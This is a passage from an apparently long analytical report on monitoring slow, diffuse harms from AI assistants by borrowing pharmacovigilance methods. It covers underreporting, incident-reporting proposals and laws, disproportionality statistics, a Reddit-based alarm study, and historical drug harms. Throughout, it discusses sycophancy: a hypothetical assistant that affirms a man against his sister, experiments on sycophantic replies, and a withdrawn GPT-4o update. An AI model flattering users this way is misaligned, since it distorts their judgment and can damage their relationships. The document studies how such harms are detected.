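| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% | Embarrassment at blaming a chatbot for a family rift |
| Insecurity | Believing it nearly impossible to tell whether the drug was responsible | 34% | 34% | Having several other explanations for the rift |

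The professionals' age, sex and experience made little difference to whether they reported. Training raises reporting rates, but García-Abeijon and colleagues note that the gain fades. They also found that the main reasons for underreporting had changed little since their previous review in 2009.

Patients give similar reasons for not reporting. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found only 13 studies that asked them. Ignorance was a factor in ten of these, affecting between 11% and 73% of patients. Some patients thought that reporting was the doctor's job, and others saw no point once the symptom had gone. In three studies, better-educated people were more likely to report. Patients sent only about 9% of all reports in 2014, but their reports tend to explain how a reaction affects daily life, which professionals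 often leave out and which would be useful to anyone monitoring social effects.

Most of these reasons explain why people don't report harms they suspect, but many people never suspect a harm in the first place. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* surveyed 132 health professionals. Of the 55 who had never reported a reaction, 43 said they would have done so if they had ever noticed one. People tend to flatter themselves in such answers, but a good part of under-reporting probably still occurs because nobody suspects a harm.

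Harms that appear long after treatment are harder to connect to the drug. A patient who gets a rash two days after starting a drug will think of the drug. If an illness appears three years later, she may have stopped taking the drug, forgotten its name, changed doctors and taken several other drugs since. The specialist who treats the late harm is often not the doctor who wrote the prescription. Each year also brings new events that could explain the illness equally well.

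The median of 94% is therefore probably too low for harms that take several years to appear. Researchers could count a reaction as unreported only if they recognised it as a reaction, and a search of hospital records will miss many slow reactions for the same reasons that doctors do.

The man in the running example has another reason not to suspect anything. After three years he may remember the quarrels well but barely remember the conversations with the assistant, which left him believing that his sister was unfair. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies strengthened this kind of belief, and a person who holds it will look for the cause of the rift in the other party. A rash does not distort the patient's judgment of the harm in this way.

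### Three proposals for AI

The proposals below all borrow from drug reporting and differ mainly in who would have to report and what would happen to the reports.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, compared 11 reporting systems, most of them in medicine, transport and computer security, and drew on 21 studies of how well such systems work. They recommend requiring developers to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour that emerges in a model, and security breaches. Everyone else could report lesser harms voluntarily. Gailmard and colleagues worry that a broader requirement would overwhelm the agency with trivial or inconsistent reports and discourage companies from taking part.

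They also want to protect people who report honestly. Their model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the US aviation regulator. A pilot who reports a dangerous mistake to the system gets some immunity from penalties such as licence suspension. Developers may need similar protection, since a company that reports a harm may be giving evidence to someone who wants to sue it.

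A developer under this scheme would not have to report anything about the affirming assistant, because nothing on the short list has happened. The man could send a voluntary report but has no reason to. His sister might send one if she found out that he had been describing their arguments to an assistant, but she could not attach the conversations and could say only that the assistant seemed to be taking his side. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that a reporting system depends on people being able to tell when a reportable event has occurred, and that nobody can work out how large a risk is without knowing how much people use the AI system.

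A family therapist would be in a better position to notice because she sees many families. If six clients in one year quoted the same assistant against their relatives, she would have several similar cases, as Lenz did with thalidomide, and she would also have some idea of how such disputes used to go. She could report this through the voluntary half of the scheme. But she would need to know that the scheme exists, find a way around her duty of confidentiality, and believe that an agency interested in security breaches wants to hear about family disputes.

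Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, put less weight on the severity of any single event. They propose that people report bad experiences with one named AI system to an administrator, who combines the reports over time and acts when a pattern meets some condition. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system (such as a hospital), or an outsider (such as a charity or a government). A report can cover more than one exchange. In one sample report, a model has spent two weeks telling the reporter's partner that they are a "chosen one".

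Dai and colleagues base their case for combining reports partly on two American databases. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System collects suspected reactions to vaccines. After doctors noticed individual cases of heart inflammation following Covid vaccination, researchers used the pooled reports to help show that the risk was concentrated in younger men. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must answer it. Academics have found troubling trends in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that followed from them.

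This proposal fits the running example best, because Dai and colleagues allow people close to a user to report. The sister could write that her brother has been consulting the assistant about her for months and has become harder to talk to. One such report would be very little evidence, since a brother can become harder to talk to for many reasons, but five hundred reports about the same assistant would be harder to dismiss. However, a brother who apologises slightly less often than he used to is not behaving strangely enough for anyone at home to notice, unlike a partner who has become convinced of being chosen.

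The administrator must also decide in advance what would count as a pattern. An analyst who tests each week's reports separately at the usual 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^52). Dai and colleagues therefore point to sequential tests, which limit the total risk of a false alarm however often the analyst looks. These tests would help detect a sudden rise in reports, but if the affirming default has been there since the product came out, there may be no rise to find, because every report comes from the period of exposure.

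Dai and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their scheme. The reports would cover only harms, so they would leave out people whom the assistant helped to leave a cruel relative. Organised groups might flood the system with complaints. A developer that ran its own scheme could ignore the results or keep them private, while an outsider would lack secure funding and the developer's records of when it changed the model. When the Mozilla Foundation collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching, YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether the reports had led it to change its recommendations. Dai and colleagues also know of no similar scheme in mainstream use for AI. In the GPT-4o episode of April 2025, complaints on social media exposed the fault instead, but that fault was obvious and often funny, and people enjoyed posting examples of it.

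The third proposal comes from medicine. "Algorithmovigilance" is Peter Embi's 2021 term for monitoring the harms of algorithms in health care, and Balendran and colleagues work out which drug-monitoring methods it could use. Anyone in contact with an AI system, including patients, could report an "adverse AI-system reaction". The report would give the system's exact version, the hardware and software around it, the events that led up to the error and the working conditions. Investigators would then try to reproduce the error, and remove or replace parts of the system one at a time to find which one caused it.

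AI monitors have an advantage over drug monitors at this last step, because a doctor can't repeat a patient's first dose. If the man's conversation and the version of the model he used both survive, an investigator can rerun the conversation many times, with and without the affirming default, and say with some confidence whether the default changed the advice. The rerun can't show whether the advice changed the man's life, which was the doubtful link to begin with. It also requires developers to keep old versions working for years and users to agree to share conversations about their families.

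Balendran and colleagues also want each system to come with a table of known harms by frequency, like the leaflet in a box of tablets, where "common" means between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients. Reports alone can't fill in such a table, because they don't show how many people used the system. The scheme also relies on somebody recognising an event as an error, but the assistant made no error that night, because it followed its default.

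*Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a later proposal for an AI platform to catch Crohn's disease early, extends the idea to complaints and changes in users' behaviour. Operators would write a monitoring plan before release, with thresholds for raising an alarm and criteria for returning to an earlier version. Deciding beforehand how much evidence is enough could shorten the time between a signal and a correction, but operators would still need to know which behaviour to watch.

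### Incident databases

Two public collections of AI incidents already exist. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and most of its entries are events reported in the news. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically gathers news stories from around the world. Balendran and colleagues reported in 2024 that it had identified 10,196 incidents and hazards since 2014. The two collections' totals are not comparable because the projects collect and group stories differently.

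Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite Stanford University's AI Index, which uses data from the AI Incident Database and counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They consider these numbers severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to report incidents and are legally required to report only very serious ones. This is plausible, but they do not estimate how many incidents are missing. The number of people using AI and journalists' interest in it both rose steeply over the same years, so the count could have more than doubled without any change in the risk per user.

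The OECD's broad definition of an incident covers a "series of events" as well as a single one, and harm to communities as well as to health and property. A gradual rise in family estrangement could qualify. But the OECD's monitor gathers incidents from the news, and newspapers are unlikely to report that a man did not call his sister. Dai and colleagues make a related point about the AI Incident Database. Its entries often concern how an institution used an AI system, such as the New Orleans police's use of banned facial recognition software, so adding them up reveals little about how any particular system behaves.

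AI products that count as medical devices, such as a system that reads heart scans, come under an older scheme. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and manufacturers must also report some malfunctions. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA come with a plan for surveillance after release, so for the rest the agency depends heavily on someone noticing and reporting a mistake. A general assistant is not a medical device merely because someone feels better after using it, so the quarrel falls outside this scheme.

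### Legal duties to report

Europe, California and New York have each passed a law that obliges some AI developers to report incidents.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
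| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death or injury from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases where a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

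The European dates are later than the original ones because the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in a package that came into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The New York date comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). Of the three duties in the table, only California's already applies.

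Under the EU Act, "high-risk" covers listed uses, such as hiring, marking exams, credit scoring and policing, and AI in products that already need safety checks. An assistant that discusses quarrels is not on the list. Article 55 separately requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. An assistant might well run on such a model, but the incident must still be serious in the sense given in the table. An estrangement would qualify only if it led to something like severe depression.

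The wording of Article 73 is also a problem for slow harms. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at the latest 15 days after learning of the incident. This is sensible for a sudden failure, but when a harm takes three years to appear, a provider can honestly say that it never became aware of a serious incident involving its system, because nobody has connected the harm to the system. The drug company in Ohio had to pass on a pharmacist's suspicion whether or not it agreed with her. Weak evidence accumulates under such a rule and might later reveal a causal link, while a provider that waits for a likely link may never see enough evidence to find one.

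Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems are in use, rather than wait for complaints. The purpose is to check that the systems still meet the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. This monitoring could therefore miss a harm outside those requirements, such as users slowly losing touch with their families over ten years.

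California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes gradual harm more explicitly. It covers the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. Ten thousand extra estrangements in a year would not qualify, because they are not a single incident and injure nobody in the law's sense. The law lets both developers and members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the definition is the same for both.

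Many of the slow effects that people worry about fall outside all three laws. If people gradually become less willing to apologise, no single day's change is big enough to report. If thirty schools adopt the same harsh rule about lateness on the advice of the same assistant, each school has only set a policy. Williams and Scurrell are concerned about young professionals who rely on AI before they have developed their own judgment. They say nobody has yet systematically documented this harm. It would consist of things these people never learned to do, and it is hard to see who would report that or what date they would give for it.

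Legislators could widen the definitions, but Gailmard and colleagues argue that vague duties produce piles of useless reports. Their objection is strong here, because a developer told to report every "harm to relationships" would have to either report thousands of ordinary family arguments or decide for itself which ones its product had caused. A more modest change would keep developers' duties narrow and make it easier for others to report a suspicion. Article 85 of the EU Act already lets anyone complain to a national authority, but only if they have grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act. The sister and the family therapist have no such grounds, although the therapist's six clients are probably the best early evidence that any reporting system could realistically receive.

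## Statistics that pick out warning signs from reports

A family therapist can notice that six clients have quoted the same AI assistant against their relatives, but the FDA and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre hold too many reports for anyone to spot patterns by reading them. Analysts instead use statistics to decide which combinations of drug and event to examine more closely. These statistics are simple and can be calculated without knowing how many people take a drug. They work fairly well for harms that rarely happen otherwise, but badly for common ones such as a family falling out.

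### Doing without a denominator

Suppose a database holds 30 reports of liver failure in people taking drug X. That is alarming if 10,000 people took the drug, but if 30 million did, about 30 might have had liver failure anyway. The FDA's database doesn't record how many people take each drug, so *Male Reproductive Disorders Associated with Antiseizure Medications* measures disproportionality instead of risk. Sales figures would help estimate how many people take a drug, but the number of cases would still be a guess because some go unreported.

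Disproportionality analysis uses a drug's other reports as a rough substitute for the number of people who took it. If drug X has nothing to do with liver failure, liver failure should make up about the same share of reports on drug X as of reports on other drugs. Some under-reporting cancels out. If doctors report 5% of all adverse events on drug X and 10% of those on other drugs, both shares are the same as they would be with full reporting. The comparison is distorted when doctors report one particular event more readily for one particular drug.

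Analysts sort the reports into four groups. Let a be the number that name both drug X and the event, b the number that name drug X without the event, c the number that name the event with other drugs, and d all the rest. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares, and comes out close to the PRR when the event is a small part of all reports:

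ROR = (a × d) / (b × c)

The information component (IC), which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses, compares the observed number of reports with E, the number to expect if drug and event were unrelated:

E = (a + b) × (a + c) / (a + b + c + d)

IC = log2[(a + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

Because the IC is a base-2 logarithm, a value of 0 means there were as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many, and 2 means four times as many.

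The table applies all three to invented figures for two events, one that people rarely report and one that they report often.

| | Rarely reported event | Commonly reported event |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on drug X that name it | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| Reports on all other drugs that name it | 500 of 100,000 (0.5%) | 5,000 of 100,000 (5%) |
| PRR | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| ROR, with 95% confidence interval | 6.2 (4.2 to 8.9) | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.6) |
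| IC, with lower 95% limit | 2.4 (1.8) | 0.3 (−0.2) |

*Metformin-associated diarrhea in FAERS* sets out a common rule for the PRR, which requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chance alone produces a chi-square that large less than one time in twenty. For the ROR, the lower end of the confidence interval must be above 1, and for the IC, the lower limit must be above 0. The rarely reported event, with a chi-square of about 118, passes every test, while the commonly reported one, with a chi-square of about 2, fails them all.

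A PRR of 6 means that liver failure makes up six times as large a share of the reports for drug X as of the reports for other drugs. It doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure six times as likely, because the ratio would also rise if people stopped reporting the drug's other side effects. Specialists therefore call such a result a signal of disproportionate reporting, and someone still has to read the cases before it counts as a signal in the ordinary sense.

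### Small counts and shrinkage

A large database contains millions of possible drug-event pairs, most with hardly any reports. If a pair has one report where 0.01 were expected, its ratio of observed to expected reports is 100, even though only one person fell ill. Many pairs will have high ratios like this by chance, so an analyst who ranked pairs by the raw ratio would spend their time on single reports.

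The half-reports in the IC formula deal with this by reducing the ratio of 100 to 1.5/0.51, or about 2.9. For drug X, with 30 reports against an expected 5.2, they only lower the ratio from 5.7 to 5.3. Statisticians call this shrinkage. In this Bayesian approach, the analyst starts from the belief that the drug and the event are unrelated, which means a ratio of 1, and revises that belief in light of the reports. Thirty reports can shift that belief much more than one can. The lower-limit formula in *Pharmacovigilance of triazole antifungal agents* adds a second safeguard by setting the limit much further below the estimate when there are few reports. For the single report, the limit is −2.2, so nobody would investigate it on that basis.

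The FDA's main program also pulls the ratio towards 1, and the strength of the pull depends on the pattern of ratios across the whole database. This shrinkage can delay the detection of a real harm, which also begins with one or two reports. *Gender and age variations in neuropsychiatric adverse events of cetirizine and levocetirizine* lists delayed signals as a drawback of the Bayesian methods and more false alarms as a drawback of the simple ratios.

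### When the illness is common

The second column of the table contains ten more reports than the expected 50. To reach a PRR of 2, drug X would need 100 reports of the common event, 50 more than expected, but only ten reports of the rare event, five more than expected.

A drug can harm many people and still produce a low ratio in the reports if the illness it causes is already common. Suppose a million people take a drug. One illness normally strikes 1 in 10,000 of them a year, and the drug multiplies that risk by six, causing 600 cases instead of 100. Another normally strikes 1 in 20, and the drug raises that risk by a fifth, causing 60,000 cases instead of 50,000. The second illness accounts for 10,000 extra cases, twenty times as many as the first, but its ratio is only about 1.2 even if the reports reflect the risks perfectly. Heart attacks in people who took the painkiller rofecoxib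 were a harm of this kind, because many of those patients were at an age when heart attacks are common anyway.

An analyst could lower the threshold to 1.1, but differences of that size are common in such data, often because the patients on one drug are older than those on another or have doctors who report more conscientiously. The 10,000 extra estrangements imagined earlier, where an affirming assistant raised the yearly risk from 1% to 1.1%, would also give a ratio of about 1.1. Collecting more reports would narrow the confidence interval, but it wouldn't make it clearer whether the increase was caused by the assistant or by the kind of people who use it.

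### Tests against known harms

To test how well the statistics work, researchers need a list of drug and event pairs for which they already know whether the drug causes the event. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) used 165 pairs where the drug does cause the event and 234 where it apparently doesn't. The events were heart attack, bleeding in the stomach or upper gut, and acute injury to the liver or kidneys. The study tested the statistics on these pairs using reports in VigiBase, which then held more than 21 million.

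The ROR missed 59 of the 165 true harms (36%) and wrongly flagged 17 of the 234 false ones (7%). The IC did almost the same. Two-fifths of the pairs on this list were real harms, but the proportion is surely much smaller among the pairs that an analyst screens in practice. If it were 1 in 100, then even with a false alarm rate of only 7%, the ROR would flag about 64 real harms and about 720 false ones out of 10,000 pairs, so roughly one flag in twelve would be right.

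Khouri and colleagues also repeated the analysis in seven versions, for instance using only American reports or only serious cases. For almost 60% of the pairs, some versions gave a flag and others didn't. Someone who wanted to clear or condemn a drug could often find a defensible analysis that did so, so Khouri and colleagues want researchers to register their methods in advance. The number of flags was still informative, since the typical true harm got a flag in five of the seven versions and the typical false one in none.

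The true harms on that list were already well known, which may have affected how often people reported them. Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014), in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, set a harder test using 62 harms that the FDA added to drug labels in 2013 and 75 unrelated pairs of the same drugs and events. They calculated the FDA's statistic using only the reports received by certain dates. Accuracy here means the chance that a randomly chosen real harm scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy was 0.81 with all the reports up to late 2013, 0.77 with those up to the end of 2011, and 0.70 with those up to the end of 2007, about five years before the label changes.

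So the scores gave only a weak warning years ahead. The median score of the real harms was 1.32 in 2007 and still only 1.65 in 2013. An analyst who required a ratio of 2 would have missed more than half of them at either date. Khouri and colleagues found something similar when they used only the reports from each drug's first five years on the market. The ROR missed 60% of the true harms, and about half of all the pairs had too few reports to calculate it.

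Harms that take longer to appear aren't necessarily harder to find with disproportionality statistics. *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* found that these statistics detected between 60% and 87% of late-onset reactions, and that the figure rose with the delay. But a typical delay of seven days was enough for a reaction to count as late-onset in some of the paper's groups. And the test could include only reactions that people had reported, while the main difficulty with a harm that takes three years to appear is getting it reported at all.

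Better formulas probably won't change these results much. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* reports that PROTECT, a European research programme, compared the usual statistics and concluded that, for a given threshold, an organisation may as well pick the one that is easiest to use. Analysing reports separately by patients' age and country helped more. However, *Performance of Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection Algorithms* (Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues, 2013) found an advantage for methods that correct for confounding and masking.

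### Masking, publicity, ageing and duplicates

Masking occurs when many reports of a reaction on other drugs hide a signal for the drug being studied. Suppose the database gains 5,000 reports on drug Z, a notorious cause of liver failure, and half of them name liver failure. Liver failure now makes up 3,000 of the 105,000 reports on drugs other than X, or 2.9%, and the PRR for drug X falls from 6 to 1.05 although nothing about drug X has changed. In the French national database, researchers removed reports of stomach bleeding on drugs already known to cause it, such as blood thinners, and previously hidden signals appeared for other drugs.

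The choice of comparison group can also hide a harm. When Khouri and colleagues compared each drug only with others for the same kind of condition, the share of true harms that the ROR missed rose from 36% to 52%, probably in part because similar drugs often share a side effect. This would be a serious problem for monitoring AI norms. An analyst with reports on a dozen assistants could compare the share of each assistant's reports that mention family rifts, but Cheng and colleagues found that affirming the user is common across models. If every assistant does it, every assistant will have a PRR of about 1, and the analyst can't tell from the PRR whether affirmation damages families.

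Publicity also distorts the ratio when it increases some kinds of complaint more than others. In 2007 a manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients of Eltroxin, a thyroid tablet that New Zealanders had taken for decades. The country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the drug in 30 years. In the next 18 months it received more than 1,400, although tests found nothing wrong with the new tablets. After television news covered the story, reports rose particularly for the symptoms mentioned on air. The ratio would have been unaffected if every kind of complaint had risen equally. *COVID-19 Vaccine-Associated Transient Global Amnesia* uses disproportionality to allow for possible over-reporting of Covid vaccine reactions, which is reasonable as long as the publicity didn't single out the event under study. Reports about chatbots are just as vulnerable to publicity. A newspaper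 story about a marriage that ended over an assistant's advice would prompt similar reports, some of them true and about events several years old.

Reporting also changes as a drug ages. In the 1980s J. C. P. Weber noticed that British reports on anti-inflammatory painkillers rose for about two years after a drug's launch and then declined, although doctors kept prescribing it. A later analysis of 62 drugs approved in the United States between 2006 and 2010 found that most didn't follow this pattern, known as the "Weber effect". Where it does occur, it can create a false signal. Suppose doctors lose interest in reporting nausea on drug X, and total yearly reports fall from 1,000 to 400, while reports of liver failure stay at 30 a year. The share of reports that name liver failure then rises from 3% to 7.5%.

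Duplicate reports can create false warning signs. A patient, her doctor and the manufacturer may each report the same reaction, with slightly different dates and spellings. FDA staff found 28 duplicates among 141 American reports of a blood disorder linked to quinine. Duplicates hardly matter when thousands of reports link a drug to a reaction, but the usual minimum for a warning sign is three, and all three may describe the same patient. An analyst would have to expect many more duplicates on social media, where people copy and repost each other's stories.

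### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

AI assistants have no equivalent of the FDA's database, so researchers have tried reading what users write in public. There is a precedent in drug monitoring, where *Web-Based Signal Detection Using Medical Forums Data in France* compared a decade of messages on patients' forums with the signals in VigiBase. For AI, the nearest thing to a working system comes from Jessica Dai, who also led the proposal for aggregated reports, and her colleagues at Berkeley. Their paper *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which opened the day after ChatGPT launched. After removing spam and deleted posts, they had 137,154 posts by 89,346 people, from December 2022 to November 2025.

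Nobody codes forum posts in a standard vocabulary, so Dai and colleagues had to build one from the posts. A language model first converted each post into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each list from a few features in a fixed set, in this case four out of 128. The features tend to correspond to topics a person would recognise, such as login problems or song lyrics. Another language model named each feature from sample posts and then labelled every post as having it or not. They dropped features that were too vague, too rare or off the subject, which left 86.

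For each feature they calculated the daily share of posts, smoothed it over 30 days, and fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases:

share on day t = β0 + Σ γj × max(0, t − τj)

Here β0 is the starting level, τj is the date of release j, and γj is the change in slope on that date, which is zero if the release made no difference. To check that a change in slope didn't depend on a few odd posts, they randomly resampled the data 100 times and kept only the changes that appeared in at least half of the samples.

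Most of the forum's history shows people getting used to ChatGPT. Posts about programming fell from 5.0% of the total in January 2023 to 1.6% in November 2025, and predictions about the technology's future fell from 5.6% to 1.7%. Presumably people kept using ChatGPT to write code but either moved to specialist forums or stopped finding it worth a post, much as doctors stop reporting a familiar side effect.

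Posts about emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% to 3.0%. Posts about feeling attached to the AI rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trend lines bend upwards at 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. The two topics overlap less than their names suggest, with only 364 posts belonging to both, out of 2,253 about therapy and 2,926 about attachment.

Some of the distortions known from drug reports can be ruled out here. A decline in other topics can't explain why the share of therapy posts grew four- or fivefold, because the total number of posts would have had to fall to about a quarter or a fifth, and it didn't. A few obsessive users can't explain the rise either, because 2,052 different people wrote the therapy posts.

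Masking is harder to dismiss. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, the forum averaged about 700 posts a day instead of the usual 125. A topic with a steady five posts a day would have dropped from 4% of posts to 0.7%, and an analyst looking only at shares would have thought interest in it had fallen.

### An alarm that runs in real time

Spotting a rise three years later is of limited use to a regulator, so Dai and colleagues also designed PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation), a method that could have run as the posts came in. One part checks every day whether the current set of features still describes new posts well, and rebuilds the set when it no longer does. It did so only three times, in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. The other part monitors chosen features for growth.

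The growth test works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets each day that the topic's share of posts will exceed a baseline, which Dai and colleagues set at 5% above its past average. After each day the money changes as follows:

new money = old money × [1 + λ × (x − μ)]

Here x is that day's share, μ is the baseline and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, which the analyst must fix before the day's posts arrive. If the topic hasn't grown, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 10 units is at most 1 in 10. The analyst therefore raises the alarm at 10 units, with at most a 10% risk of a false alarm however many years the test runs.

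The guarantee makes the method slow when the share is small. If the baseline is 5% and the true share rises to 8% and stays there, even the largest permitted bet earns 3% a day, and the alarm comes after about 78 days. Watching several topics at once takes longer because the analyst has to divide the permitted risk among them. With three topics, each needs to reach 30 units.

Starting from the features available in April 2024, if the test had monitored only people's reliance on ChatGPT as a therapist or confidant, it would have raised an alarm on 20 October 2024. Monitoring three topics would have delayed that alarm to 29 October, and monitoring all 64 would have delayed it to 17 December. The earliest date is about five months after the release of GPT-4o and six months before the sycophantic update that OpenAI had to withdraw.

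Dai and colleagues stress that this was months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effect. That is true of the growth in emotional use, but the general concern was already public. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o, from August 2024, had a section on emotional reliance, and newspapers were writing about chatbots as therapists that October. An alarm would have given people a measurement of something they already suspected.

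The alarm also depended on someone choosing the right feature. The first set of features, from March 2023, already included one for using ChatGPT as a therapist, but it represented later posts so poorly that the test never raised an alarm, even when that was the only feature monitored. In the second set, a feature for gratitude towards ChatGPT would have raised an alarm on about 25 October 2024, but Dai and colleagues doubt that anyone at the time would have thought it worth monitoring. They picked the therapy features by hand, already knowing what had happened. Someone monitoring all 64 features in 2024 could have received the alarm only two months later, but would then have had to work out which alarms mattered.

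### Posts, people and harm

The share of posts that mention a behavior is a poor guide to how many people do it. Reddit's users are younger, whiter, more male and better educated than the population, and they write about what is new or upsetting. In a September 2025 working paper from OpenAI, 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship and social or emotional matters. Yet in the week after GPT-5 was released, at least 30% of the forum's complaints about it involved emotional engagement. Dai and colleagues see this gap as some evidence of how much such use matters to people. It may well be, but the gap could also arise because people who have lost a companion complain more than people who have lost help with spreadsheets. Neither figure is a count of users, and conversation logs would come closer to providing one.

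The posts also don't measure harm. About 20% of posts about therapy describe ChatGPT's positive impact on the writer's life, compared with 1.8% of posts in general. Some of these writers are probably right that it helped them. Others may be like the man who went to bed feeling better after the assistant blamed his sister, and their posts would look the same.

Dai and colleagues say they make no formal causal claim. Their fitted lines could bend only on release dates, and the candidates on either side of GPT-4o's release on 13 May 2024 were 10 January and 30 July. A bend at GPT-4o means that 13 May fitted better than those two dates, so something else that happened that spring could have produced it. In April, for example, OpenAI began letting people use ChatGPT without an account and gave it a memory of past conversations. The study also had no comparison group of people who kept using the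 old model.

In drug monitoring terms, the method detects a change in exposure. If the man had posted that ChatGPT was a better listener than his family, his post would have counted towards the rise two years before any estrangement, whether or not one followed. This could still be useful for a slow harm, because researchers alerted in October 2024 could have started following such users while most were still on speaking terms with their relatives.

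## Drug harms that took years to recognise

Researchers can use an alarm about growing use to decide which people to follow, but somebody still has to notice the harm. For diethylstilbestrol, rofecoxib and hormone therapy after the menopause, noticing it took between five and more than thirty years. A study of 40 families revealed the harm from diethylstilbestrol, and randomised trials with thousands of patients revealed the other two. Which method worked depended mostly on how common the illness was among people who had never taken the drug, and on how long it took to appear.

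### Diethylstilbestrol and a cancer in daughters

Doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, from 1938 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage and premature labour. An estimated 2 to 4 million pregnant women took it or a similar drug, according to the case report *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, about 5% of pregnant women in the United States did so, according to *Vaginal Adenocarcinoma*, a review of the cancer that DES was later found to cause.

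The cancer appeared in the daughters of women who had taken the drug. Between 1966 and 1969, a Boston hospital treated seven patients aged 15 to 22 for adenocarcinoma of the vagina, mostly the clear-cell type. Vaginal cancer is rare, usually affects women over 50 and usually starts in a different kind of cell, so seven cases at one hospital in four years was highly unusual.

Arthur Herbst and two colleagues looked for the cause of the cancer with a case-control study, which compares the past exposures of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. They added an eighth patient from another hospital. As controls for each patient, they chose four girls born in the same hospital as her within a few days of her birth. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, and none of the 32 controls' mothers had. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance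 that all seven exposed mothers would be in the patients' group is about 1 in 2.3 million, because only 8 of the roughly 18.6 million ways to choose 7 mothers from 40 would put them all there.

Forty families were enough to link DES to this cancer because almost nothing else causes it in young women. Only about 1 in 750 exposed daughters develops it. If DES had instead caused as many cases of an illness that a fifth of young women get anyway, the rate among exposed daughters would have risen from 20% to about 20.1%, and Herbst would have had no cluster to investigate.

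Earlier evidence was unlikely to reveal the cancer. In 1953 a Chicago trial of about 1,600 pregnant women found that DES didn't prevent miscarriage, though many doctors went on prescribing it. About 840 of the women took the drug, and they would have had about 420 daughters. Even if the researchers had followed every daughter for decades, they would have had only a 43% chance of seeing even one case. Voluntary reports were also unlikely to reveal the cancer, because a gynaecologist treating a 17-year-old had little reason to ask what her mother had taken before she was born.

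The first cases also made the latency look shorter than it can be. In 1970 the oldest exposed daughters were barely over 30, so any cancers that took 40 years to develop had not yet appeared. *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) cites a later review of 420 cases, which were mostly in younger women but had a small second peak at age 42. Half a century after Herbst's study, White, Weir and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were still examining whether the extra risk lasted as this generation aged. Their study, *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (2022), compared women born from 1947 to 1971 with women born earlier.

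### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in May 1999. Older anti-inflammatory painkillers can cause stomach bleeding, and rofecoxib was supposed to cause less of it. More than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004.

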